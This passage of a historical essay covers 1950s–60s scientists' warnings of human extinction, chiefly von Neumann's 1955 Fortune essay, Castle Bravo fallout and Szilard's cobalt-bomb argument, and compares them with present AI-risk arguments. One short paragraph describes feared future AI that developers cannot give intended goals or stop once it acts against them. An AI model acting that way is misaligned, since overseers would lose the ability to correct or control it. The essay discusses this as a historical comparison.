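# Early warnings that technology could destroy humanity (1950–1969), compared with present arguments about advanced AI

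## Why scientists began to fear for the whole species after 1945

In the decade after the Second World War, scientists began to argue publicly about human extinction. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. By 1954 it had tested a weapon about a thousand times more powerful, and laboratories on several continents had found its radioactive debris. Between 1950 and 1969, physicists, mathematicians, biologists and philosophers argued that hydrogen bombs, biological weapons, runaway growth and learning machines could end civilisation or the human species.

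Philosophers now call a danger of this size an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term in 2002, so using it for the dangers described in 1955 applies a later category to earlier texts.

Writers of the period often failed to distinguish three claims that need different evidence. The mildest is that a new war would kill many millions of people, as the last one had done with older weapons. A graver claim is that civilisation would collapse, with cities, governments and industry failing and the survivors returning to subsistence farming. The gravest is that nobody would survive. Extinction is an existential risk by definition, while a collapse counts as one only if the survivors could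 never rebuild. Proof that one bomb can destroy any city fully supports the first claim and partly supports the second. It gives very little support to the third, because people also live in places that no military would target.

### From fission to fusion

The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb, also called a thermonuclear weapon, draws much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. It needs a fission bomb as a trigger because the fusion fuel ignites only at very high temperature and pressure.

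American officials began to consider a hydrogen bomb seriously after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In a memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, described a "Super" bomb that could destroy 100 square miles or more. They asked their scientific advisers whether to build it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, replied that such a bomb would be in a different category from the atomic bomb. Once designers had solved the problem of ignition, there would be no limit to its explosive power, since the fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger bomb. The only limit would be how much an aircraft could carry, and using a ship or submarine would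 remove that limit.

The committee estimated that a Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb and damage 20 to 100 times the area. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the two-thirds power (100^(2/3) is about 22, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100). Blast is therefore an inefficient way to threaten a species. Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, estimated that a single Super would destroy from 150 to about 1,000 square miles or more. Earth has some 57 million square miles of land, so at 1,000 square miles each, it would take tens of thousands of bombs to cover it. But the committee noted that a Super's radioactive products would increase in direct proportion to its fuel, and wind can carry them far beyond the blast.

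Six members, including Oppenheimer, recommended that the United States never build the weapon. They feared that radioactivity from even a few large bombs could have worldwide effects, and they called a weapon of unlimited power an intolerable threat to "the future of the human race". Fermi and Rabi proposed that all nations pledge not to develop it, and wrote that its existence would be "a danger to humanity as a whole". Neither group estimated how many explosions would endanger the species, and Fermi and Rabi said that nobody could yet foresee the results of releasing so much radioactivity. Both groups wrote mostly about the slaughter of civilians and the moral standing of the United States. Those arguments concerned millions of deaths, and neither group did much to connect them to its warnings about the human race.

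President Truman overrode the advice in January 1950. In late 1952 American scientists exploded the first thermonuclear device, code-named Ivy Mike, in the Marshall Islands. It yielded about 10 megatons, the equivalent of 10 million tons of TNT, but it needed liquid hydrogen fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the next design used solid fuel, which made the device much smaller and lighter.

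### The Bravo test and its fallout

Scientists tested the new design on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. They expected the test, named Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. It was the largest nuclear test in American history, and *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (National Security Archive, 2014) describes it as the worst.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, disputes popular accounts that blame the disaster on the surprising yield or a sudden change in the wind. The designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had calculated 15 megatons as an upper limit and sent that figure to the scientists in charge of the test eleven days beforehand. The high-altitude winds blew within about ten degrees of the forecast. A bomb of the expected size would also have contaminated the inhabited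 islands, since a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud nearly as large. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and the agency, which both had an interest in the verdict, but they cite the telegrams and weather charts of the time.

Bravo's fallout was heavy largely because the bomb stood on a reef. The explosion sucked up pulverised coral, which became coated with radioactive material and fell back in coarse grains within hours. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton "Tsar Bomba" of 1961 was more than three times as powerful as Bravo but left far less fallout, because its fireball never touched the ground.

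White flakes of coral from the hydrogen bomb test fell over about 7,000 square miles. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, as did the 23 crewmen of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat that had been working 14 miles outside the danger area declared by the US Navy. The boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (2023), the historian and philosopher Émile P. Torres calls him the only direct casualty of thermonuclear weapons so far. The National Security Archive says more cautiously that he died of liver ailments that the radiation may have worsened. The crew's return to port ended the secrecy around the test. At the end of March, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city", and added that he meant any city.

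That statement was still about cities, whereas the fear for the species came from how far the debris from the Bravo test spread. Scientists detected traces of it in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe, and in 1955 American civil defence officials told the public that winds could carry deadly fallout nearly 200 miles. A detectable trace at 5,000 miles is very different from a lethal dose at 200. To conclude from Bravo that a war could end humanity, one had to assume that the war would involve many such explosions near the ground, and that together they would raise the worldwide traces to a lethal level.

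Nobody in 1954 had the data to confirm or refute this. Experts even disagreed about which kind of test was worse for the planet. The chemist Willard Libby, by then a member of the General Advisory Committee, argued that coral debris carried radioactive material down near the test site, so exploding a bomb on a barge in deep water might leave more of that material to spread around the globe. Other members found the idea implausible. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the dispute remained unresolved for lack of measurements.

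### What was new in the 1950s

People imagined the end of the world long before 1945, but Moynihan shows that in the older myths and philosophies, worlds perish and return, or gods and an afterlife preserve whatever mattered. The idea that humans might vanish for good while the universe carried on without them is only a few centuries old. People could conceive of it once naturalists accepted, by the 1790s, that fossils came from extinct species, and it grew more troubling as nineteenth-century telescopes showed that most of space is empty. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) describes a plague that kills nearly everyone, and in 1844 the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky imagined an overcrowded and exhausted humanity blowing itself up. According to *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), Samuel Butler raised the prospect of extinction by self-improving machines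 as early as 1863. Many educated people in the nineteenth century thought human extinction was possible, but hardly any thought it was urgent. Moynihan dates the change to about 1950, when nuclear weapons made extinction a policy problem rather than a speculation.

Torres dates the turn later and ties it to the Bravo test. The best evidence is a change in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's warnings. In August 1945 he wrote that unless people acquired some common sense "we shall all perish", which sounds like extinction. But the worst case he described was a collapse, with all large cities lost and a world of "small independent agricultural communities", as in the Dark Ages. In December 1954, in a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril", he told six or seven million listeners that a war with hydrogen bombs was quite likely to end the human race, and he cited the Japanese fishermen hit by the dust.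 The talk became the basis of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto the following year.

Torres slightly overstates the case in writing that there were almost no references to human extinction before 1954. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere, a fear his colleagues soon dismissed. The advisers of 1949 wrote of a threat to the human race from radioactivity. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a bomb jacketed with cobalt could kill everyone on Earth, and 19 per cent of Americans told Gallup that another world war would mean an end to mankind. But Teller's worry and the advisers' warning were secret, most of the 1949 report stayed secret until 1974, and nobody had built the weapon Szilard described. After Bravo, the public knew of sick fishermen, contaminated tuna and fallout measurements from several continents, so a writer who spoke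 of extinction could point to a way it might happen.

Torres thinks the fear of extinction was reasonable given the science of the day, but mistaken. Recent studies suggest that even an all-out thermonuclear war would leave survivors, because people live in places as remote as Siberia, the Amazon and islands in the middle of the Pacific. Torres guesses that people who now expect artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) to cause extinction are making the same mistake, but concedes that a thousand failed prophecies do not show that the next one is false.

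### Who gave the warnings

Scientists who had worked on the bomb were the first to organise. A group in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose first issue came out four months after Hiroshima. They believed politicians would act responsibly only if an informed public pressed them. In 1947 the magazine put a clock on its cover, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The editor moved the clock from seven minutes to midnight to three after the Soviet test of 1949, and it stood at two by 1953, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons. The biologist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes genetic mutations, promoted the concern that fallout could do catastrophic harm, as Beard and Bronson relate. In 1957 Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat founded the Pugwash Conferences, which kept scientists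 from both sides of the Cold War talking to each other.

Other warnings came from outside the disarmament movement. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb and favoured building the hydrogen bomb, published "Can We Survive Technology?" in the business magazine *Fortune* in 1955. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who studied control and communication in machines, and Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who had turned to studying population, both published warnings in the journal *Science* in 1960. The statistician I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines appeared in a 1965 volume of technical reviews on computing.

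The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in 1956 that history had moved from an age in which all people are mortal, to one in which all people can be killed, to one in which humankind as a whole can be killed. Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist and philosopher, wrote in 1958 that mankind would perish physically unless its moral and political condition changed. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the marine biologist Rachel Carson wrote that the central problem of the age, alongside nuclear extinction, was the contamination of the environment by pesticides and other poisons.

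A comparison with AI has to select from this literature. Anders and Jaspers were mostly concerned with what the bomb meant for ethics and politics, and Carson with damage that builds up slowly in living things. Von Neumann, Szilard, von Foerster, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Wiener and Good each named a particular technology or trend and described how it could get out of control. Their claims were specific enough for contemporaries to dispute and, in several cases, for later events to test. Wiener and Good were also writing about thinking machines, years before anyone could build one close to the ones they described.

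People who fear advanced AI today expect machines that surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work, including the design of further machines. They doubt that developers could reliably give such a system the goals they intend, or stop it once it was acting against them. They also expect competition between companies and between states to drive development forward anyway. In the worst case, they think, humanity would permanently lose control of its future or die out.

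## Von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?"

John von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, warned about technology in general, whereas most of the early warnings concerned a single invention. It was part of "The Fabulous Future", a series in which the magazine asked well-known Americans, including the politician Adlai Stevenson, Chief Justice Earl Warren and the union leader George Meany, to picture the country in 1980. Ellenberg (2025), in *Americans to Celebrate*, describes the series as cheerful apart from a few worries about conformity and communism, and von Neumann's article as the exception. In a note above the article, the editors called his outlook "constructive pessimism".

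Few people knew the new weapons better than von Neumann. During the war he worked on implosion, the technique of squeezing a bomb's core with ordinary explosives. *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's (1957) obituary in *Life* magazine, credits this work with bringing the atomic bomb forward by at least a year. Von Neumann's later work with computers brought the hydrogen bomb forward by months. In 1954 he directed the studies that revived the American programme for intercontinental missiles, and that October President Eisenhower appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission. *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), records that he then gave up all his other commitments except the chairmanship of the missile committee.

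Von Neumann took the danger seriously. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) includes his April 1954 testimony that wartime scientists "suddenly were dealing with something with which one could blow up the world". But when he argued in *Fortune* a year later that nobody could hold a technology back, he was working to speed up the development of one. He therefore had an interest in that conclusion, and his arguments for it need checking with this in mind.

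### Running out of room

The industrial revolution supplied cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communications, and each of these made the other two more effective. Von Neumann argues in *Can We Survive Technology?* that people mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time, rather than to finish the same work sooner, because human reaction times, habits and physiology set the pace of most activities. A merchant with a telegraph (the example is not von Neumann's) still needs an afternoon to settle an order, but he can settle it with a firm on another continent. So each operation affected a larger area than before, and political, economic and cultural units grew to match.

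Von Neumann held that from the middle of the eighteenth century to the early twentieth, the spread of industry over new territory and the growing political integration of the world absorbed the tensions that technology caused. He called this expansion a safety factor. It stops working once industrial operations reach the size of the Earth, and he thought that by 1955 they nearly had. He therefore attributed the crisis to the mismatch between technologies that operate across the planet and states that each govern only part of it, rather than to anyone's mistake.

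His evidence came from war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to be adequate military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, and nuclear weapons certainly did. He predicted that any existing nation would soon be as fragile in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

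The military case is persuasive, but it does not quite fit the theory, because here technology did shorten a process. An intercontinental missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour, while a bomber needs many hours. This is dangerous because the attack gets faster but the people who must respond to it do not. Von Neumann partly acknowledged this when he wrote that a minor advance in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

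His claim about room to expand has a different weakness. He gave no example of a conflict that expansion had defused, and the period he had in mind included the Napoleonic Wars and the conquest of much of Africa and Asia. He called the world "undersized and underorganized", but the Earth's size limits only the territorial part of his safety factor. States can still improve the world's organisation by merging, or binding themselves to common rules, until one system covers the planet.

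### Four technologies and what they share

Von Neumann expected the strain to grow because four kinds of technology were advancing at once. The first was nuclear energy. Engineers had worked on reactors for only fifteen years, mostly to make plutonium. Yet he judged that reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States and might already beat them in countries where fuel cost more. He expected better reactors and perhaps, in the long run, ways to release nuclear energy other than fission. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, with coal and oil used mainly as raw materials for the chemical industry.

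Von Neumann turned next to automation. Automatic control goes back to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, but vacuum tubes and semiconductors had changed its scale. Machines with as many as 10,000 vacuum tubes were carrying out millions of planned actions per second and making only a few errors a day or a week. He expected them to control industrial processes and to help with logistics and economic planning. He discussed communications more briefly, and partly as the same subject, since control within an organisation depends on moving information. He also expected transport to improve, especially if energy became cheap.

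He gave far more space to climate control, an industry that did not yet exist. He thought people could change the Earth's temperature by changing how much of the Sun's energy it keeps. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, reflecting sunlight. He estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen years, or if there had been five such eruptions, the world might have cooled by six degrees. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present.

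Von Neumann thought engineers could melt an ice sheet by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over it, so that it reflected less sunlight. He estimated that this would require investment on the scale of building a railway system. The hard part was predicting the results in detail, which he thought scientists would soon be able to do.

Von Neumann considered all four technologies dual-use. The knowledge needed to improve a climate could also be used to wreck an enemy's, and the bomb was only an extreme application of the nuclear technology also used in power stations. The technologies' effects also tended to reach the whole Earth. Measures taken in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, so climate control would tie nations' affairs together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war had. He concluded that the danger lay in technological power itself rather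 than in any particular invention, and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could unsettle the world.

The argument is too strong as a general rule. Antibiotics are among the most useful inventions of the century and have unsettled very little, while Szilard's cobalt bomb would have been extremely destructive and had no other use. The argument does show that great power over nature makes great harm possible, but the harm happens only if somebody misuses the power or loses control of it and everyone else lacks a defence.

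In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) accepts the general argument and looks for what might defeat it. As people understand the world better, individuals and small groups gain more power to do good and harm, and eventually somebody may find what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple way to do catastrophic damage. Bostrom had already proposed a similar idea, the "vulnerable world hypothesis". But over the past four centuries, when individual power grew fastest, interpersonal violence fell and most people became much safer. One common explanation is that norms and institutions improved faster than the means of doing harm.

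Nielsen adds that a recipe's danger depends on the circumstances. A pathogen that would devastate one population is harmless to another that is immune, and long-range missiles matter less if somebody has already built an effective shield. A recipe that no defence could stop in any circumstances would be an exception. He thinks easily made self-replicating machines might be one, and he sees little protection against such a recipe except preventing its development. If any such recipes exist, von Neumann was right that danger comes with power. For all other recipes, the danger depends partly on the order in which people invent things, which von Neumann did not discuss.

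### Why he rejected prohibition

Von Neumann called the obvious response, banning the invention or development of dangerous technologies, a "pseudosolution". He was not referring to bans on their use.

Von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". The sciences behind them are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technical progress would stop the harmful techniques. As evidence, he cited military secrecy, which contains dangerous knowledge for perhaps five years. He argued that any attempt to divide a field into useful and harmful subjects would break down within ten years.

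This is good evidence that knowledge spreads, but weaker evidence that weapons must follow, because a bomb also requires uranium or plutonium, large factories and usually a test, all of which are harder to hide than an idea. A five-year delay may also be useful. Von Neumann blamed the crisis on the speed of progress, and if the problem is that societies cannot adjust quickly enough, delaying a dangerous technique by five years would give them five more years to adjust. He dismissed so short a delay because he thought a ban would have to last, and he never considered slowing technology down as an alternative to stopping it.

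Von Neumann also objected that a ban would be hard to enforce. Since harmful techniques have military value, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who keep it. The ban would therefore have to cover the whole world, and only an authority of enormous scope could impose it. But if nations had already agreed to set up such an authority, they would have solved the conflicts that made the technology dangerous, so the ban could not be the means of solving them.

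The logic is sound for a ban that must never fail. A looser arrangement, in which rivals watch each other, could hold where cheating is easy to spot and gains the cheat little before the others respond. Later arms treaties relied on this, but von Neumann did not discuss it. Blair reports that after the war he thought world government was inevitable, and the sooner the better, but impossible while Soviet communism controlled half the globe.

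His last objection, which he considered the most important, was that prohibition is contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age. He thought people would accept it only if the disasters they feared had already happened and had destroyed their faith in technological civilisation. Two world wars had not destroyed that faith, and the places that suffered worst had returned to industrial life with remarkable energy. He concluded that "the counsel of restraint is unlikely to be heeded".

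This prediction about what people will put up with rests on thin evidence. People who rebuild the factories in a bombed city show that they want jobs and goods, but they might still be glad to do without hydrogen bombs. The six scientists who advised the United States in 1949 never to build one were hardly opposed to industry. According to Blair, when American scientists were divided over the bomb, von Neumann said the question was not whether to build it but "when do we start calculating?" He then went to Los Alamos and began planning the computations.

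### Abolishing war, or a long run of small decisions

Von Neumann thought it would be much better to abolish war than to ban technologies, since a world without war would have little reason to use the dangerous ones. He doubted this would happen. The desire for peace was strong and seemed worldwide, but part of it was emotional and rested on memories of 1939 to 1945. The revulsion that followed the First World War had given way to the pressure of a political crisis within about twenty years. The practical case against war was stronger than ever because the next one could be so much more destructive, but people had believed the same before earlier wars and had fought them anyway. Von Neumann conceded that the danger was real this time, but he saw no guarantee that a real danger restrains people better than one they only believe in.

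Von Neumann thought the only remaining safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year. He thought it unreasonable to expect a cure-all and warned against taking proposed reforms too seriously. He believed new forms of politics would be necessary, but experience had shown him that technology transforms society in ways nobody can foresee. Most first guesses about the right response are therefore wrong. He specified only the qualities people would need: patience, flexibility and intelligence.

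Scott Alexander, in a review of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of von Neumann, remarks that this sounds like the smartest man in the world admitting he's not sure what to do. That seems right, since the essay proposes no institution or treaty and gives no way to tell a correct decision from a wrong one. But the advice has some merit. When nobody can predict the effects of a large reform, a government that moves in small steps can notice a mistake and reverse it, while one that commits everything to a single large plan may not get the chance.

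This method works by making mistakes and learning from them, so it fails if one mistake is fatal. Von Neumann asked for a long sequence in which every decision is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that each year carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreparable error. The chance of avoiding one is then about 78 per cent (0.99^25) over the 25 years from 1955 to 1980, and about 37 per cent over a century. Careful daily judgment might reduce the yearly risk, but to be safe in the long run people would have to keep reducing it, and that calls for lasting changes of the kind he declined to describe.

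Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through, "after varying amounts of trouble". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he says that earlier generations came through because they had room to expand, and that this room had run out.

Von Neumann wrote of mass destruction, unstable nations and possibilities "even more awful" than nuclear war, but despite the essay's title, he did not claim that humans might die out. He described no sequence of events that would kill everyone and did not estimate deaths. His argument supports expecting repeated and worsening crises. Whether any of them could be an existential risk depends on weapons and effects that he left others to examine.

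### Preventive war

Von Neumann apparently wanted the United States to start a war with the Soviet Union a few years before he wrote of abolishing war. Blair reports that after 1945 he urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union could develop its own. By 1950, when anyone talked of bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would reply "why not today?", and if they suggested five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

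Historians and essayists have repeated the remark ever since, but Blair did not say who heard it. Alexander notes that the same obituary also gives no source for another famous story. Ulam, who knew von Neumann for 25 years, confirms the state of mind behind the remark, writing that after the war von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity extremely likely.

Others shared this view. Time's *Background For War* describes "preventive war" as a common subject of conversation among Americans who feared a Soviet bomb. The Secretary of the Navy had raised the idea in public, and the Air Force had suspended a general for offering to destroy Russia's five atomic bomb sites in a week. President Truman stopped official talk of it.

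Alexander reconstructs the reasoning from von Neumann's mathematics. In a game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player following the minimax rule assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging move available, and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the late 1940s neither side could have struck back after losing its cities and bases, so whoever attacked first would win outright. Under the minimax rule, America should therefore expect a Soviet attack as soon as the Soviet Union has enough bombs, and strike before then.

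Events turned out differently. Both countries built forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which removed the advantage of striking first, and Soviet leaders did not behave like players in a textbook game. The model also wrongly treated nuclear war as a game in which one side gains what the other loses. Two countries that destroy each other both lose, so the minimax rule in this form does not apply. Ulam suspected that an "over-formalized game theory approach" had made his friend von Neumann too ready to explain history by rational calculation.

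By 1955 the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear weapon, and von Neumann's essay does not suggest a first strike. He wrote that it would be presumptuous to say firmly whether war would come by 1980. In the 1940s he had felt surer that it was coming, so he had recommended a first strike that would have killed a great many people to prevent a war that did not happen.

### The forecasts against the record

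Von Neumann hedged most of his predictions, and later accounts tend to drop the hedges. Ellenberg, for example, summarises him as saying that fossil fuels had already warmed the world by a degree, but von Neumann wrote only that they "may have".

| What von Neumann wrote in 1955 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Energy may be free within a few decades | Nuclear power stations spread, but in 1980 people still paid for their electricity, and they do now |
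| Intervention in the climate will probably come within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine | No state controls the climate of any region, and cloud seeding remains a small and local business |
| Carbon dioxide may have warmed the world by about 1°F | Scientists confirmed the mechanism and the direction, though carbon dioxide probably caused only part of the warming up to 1955 |
| Whether war will come by 1980 is a question nobody can answer firmly | The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly |
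| Other countries will at best acquire destructive capabilities of their own, as Britain is doing | France tested a bomb in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, and most experts believe that Israel also built one |

Von Neumann's forecasts were best on politics, where he expected the bomb to spread and declined to guess about war. They were worst on engineering, although he knew that field far better. Some of his engineering errors reflected the optimism of the period. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, his chairman at the Atomic Energy Commission, had made a similar prediction about the price of electricity. On climate control, von Neumann underestimated how hard it would be to predict the effects of an intervention, even though he had named this as the main difficulty.

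The failures weaken his argument, because free energy and climate control were two of his main examples of techniques whose effects reach the whole Earth. The remaining examples, nuclear weapons and communications, were enough to support his prediction of a crisis, but not of steadily multiplying crises. Events did bear out his warning that once people could alter the climate, they would exploit that power. Rain making was the only part of it that existed in 1955, and between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes.

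Von Neumann cited warming from carbon dioxide as evidence that people could steer the climate but never listed it among the dangers, which seems odd now. He was looking for techniques that somebody might turn into weapons, so he overlooked a worldwide harm that nobody intended and that built up from millions of useful engines and furnaces. Warming is a better example than any he chose of his belief that danger comes with useful technology.

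### Computers and the "singularity"

Von Neumann did as much as anyone to create the modern computer, but in the essay he presented computers as instruments of control, never as a danger in themselves. He listed automation among the technologies that can "lend themselves to destruction" but gave no example of how it might, and in the essay only people make decisions.

In "Defense in Atomic War", an article from his years on the commission, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945. Annual doubling produces about a thousandfold increase in ten years. According to Blair, von Neumann spent part of his last illness working on a theory of the brain that would also apply to computers. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not one day build a machine that performed most of the brain's functions and made more machines like itself.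 Blair doesn't mention von Neumann having any fear of such machines.

According to The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021), von Neumann told his wife Klari one night in 1945 that the computer would one day be more important than the bomb, and potentially more dangerous. Konstantin Kakaes quotes him as telling her that he and his colleagues were creating a monster that would change history, "provided there is any history left", and adds that, by her account, the computers scared him most. Klari is the only source for both reports. If she was right, he privately held a fear that he left out of his best-known statement on the dangers of technology ten years later.

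The omission also left a gap in his argument. He had reasoned that technology makes operations larger rather than faster because human reactions set the pace. A few pages later, he described machines that perform millions of actions a second without waiting for anyone. Where such machines make the decisions as well as do the work, human reaction times no longer limit the speed of a process, but he did not consider this consequence.

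The sentence from Ulam's memoir that later writers on AI quote most often describes a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam writes that these seemed to be leading towards an "essential singularity" in human history, after which people's affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The sentence comes just after a passage in which von Neumann worries that humanity might one day lose interest in science. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero, where it has no value. Applied to history, the word suggests a point beyond which existing trends cannot be extended.

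The words are Ulam's, but Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that a magazine article presented them as von Neumann's own statement of 1958, the year after he died. Ulam (1957) wrote to Oppenheimer that he had drafted the memoir in haste, though he expected to have time for changes. In the memoir, he does not date the conversation, say which of them first used the word, or mention intelligent machines. He also does not explain whether human affairs would end at this point or only change beyond recognition.

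## Could hydrogen bombs end humanity? Szilard, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and Kahn

The physicist Leo Szilard had tried to work out whether any weapon could kill everyone, a question von Neumann did not ask when he later described his crisis. In February 1950, less than four weeks after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Szilard told an American radio audience that a government could rig such bombs to kill every person on Earth. In July 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race even if nobody intended it. The strategist Herman Kahn argued in 1960 that a country could survive a nuclear war and rebuild.

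### Szilard's radioactive dust

Szilard spoke on the *Round Table*, a discussion programme that the University of Chicago produced with the broadcaster NBC. The other speakers were the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz and the chemist Harrison Brown. In the programme's pamphlet, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), Szilard explains that Truman had announced the bomb without telling the public what it meant. The pamphlet also reprints a statement from two weeks earlier, in which Einstein wrote that a successful hydrogen bomb would bring the annihilation of all life "within the range of technical possibilities", but gave no figures.

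The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the discussion that April. Bethe said that enough ordinary hydrogen bombs would fill the air with long-lived radioactive carbon and might make life impossible. Szilard thought this would take a very large number of bombs. He was more worried about bombs deliberately altered to produce as much dangerous radioactivity as possible. The explosions would throw radioactive dust into the upper atmosphere, and it would settle across the whole planet over several years. He calculated that a large country could obtain enough material to kill everyone. He named no material during the broadcast, but the printed version mentions cobalt as an example, and people soon spoke of the cobalt bomb.

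Szilard expected listeners to ask who would want to kill everybody, and he answered with a story about blackmail. In the story, America is about to win a ten-year war against Russia, and the Russians announce that they will set off their bombs and kill the whole world if American forces come any further. Szilard did not think America could go on. Either country could make itself invincible this way, even while losing. When Brown asked whether any nation would carry out such a threat, Szilard said he did not know. But he thought either side might make the threat, and he asked who would risk ignoring it. His argument therefore requires only a small chance that the threat is sincere.

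Brown also asked whether a country could kill its enemy's population and spare its own. Szilard replied that this depended on winds that nobody could yet predict. Dust that stays up for years spreads everywhere, so the speakers agreed that it would be easier to kill everyone in the world than just some people. Moving Americans out of the big cities would protect them from blast, but not from dust, which would also fall on the countryside. Szilard estimated that a full programme would move 30 to 60 million people, and that dispersing the coastal cities alone would cost at least $15 billion a year.

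David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the broadcast three days later. He called the scientists "oracles of annihilation" and said they were helping the communists by spreading hopelessness, and perhaps giving the Russians ideas. Szilard replied that Lilienthal had not called the statements untrue, only frightening. He agreed that nobody should scare people for no purpose, but said that people in a burning house need to know it is on fire.

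Other critics disputed the science. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reports that physicists as well informed as the speakers reacted with astonishment or distaste, and the magazine compared the speakers to Chicken Little. The physicists pointed out that nobody knew how much continued radiation kills a person, or how a hydrogen bomb would work. A bomb's cloud looks huge in a photograph but would be a speck on the map of a continent, and spreading it over a whole country would dilute it until it was almost harmless. This was a good reply to Brown, who had claimed in an earlier broadcast that a line of ordinary hydrogen bombs across Europe could sterilise western Russia. It was weaker against Szilard, who had already assumed that the dust would spread evenly over the whole Earth and had calculated how much would still be lethal. The critics said only that the quantity he needed would have to be "improbably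 large".

James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked the quantity and published his results in the *Bulletin* that October. His conclusions, as summarized in the newspaper article *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, were milder than its headline. Arnold thought it might be possible to build a bomb that killed almost everyone, but it would cost at least $4 billion to $40 billion and take five or ten years, so there was no immediate danger. He doubted that it would kill every last person because, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950), the dust would leave some areas relatively uncontaminated.

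Arnold had doubts about the last survivors because he dropped Szilard's assumption that the dust would form an even layer, but he confirmed most of what Szilard had said. Szilard expected the arms race to cost the United States $40 billion a year once it had paid for defence and dispersal, so even Arnold's highest cost estimate equalled a single year of that spending. Arnold called it ominous that current technology came so close to a workable means of self-destruction. The Crimson's columnist complained that two practical men were debating the price of killing humanity while nobody asked whether people were clever enough to prevent it.

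As far as anyone outside the weapons programmes knows, no country has built a cobalt bomb. Szilard claimed that building one was possible and that the threat would be useful, but he did not predict that a country would do it. Arnold's check supported a weaker version of the first claim.

### The manifesto of July 1955

Szilard's bomb would be built only if somebody wanted it, but Russell and Einstein asked whether an ordinary war with hydrogen bombs would have the same result. In his radio talk of December 1954, Russell had suggested that neutral countries set up a commission to study the effects of nuclear war. He then settled on a declaration by a few eminent scientists from different countries, according to *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an essay from the McMaster University archive that holds his papers.

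Russell drafted the text so that people on both sides of the Cold War could sign it. He wanted communists among the signatories, but he knew that critics would dismiss the statement if it seemed to come from a pro-Soviet organisation. Einstein agreed with this plan and signed in April 1955, days before his death. Several scientists Russell invited declined. On 9 July he presented the statement to reporters in London, and news of Einstein's deathbed signature helped to get it noticed.

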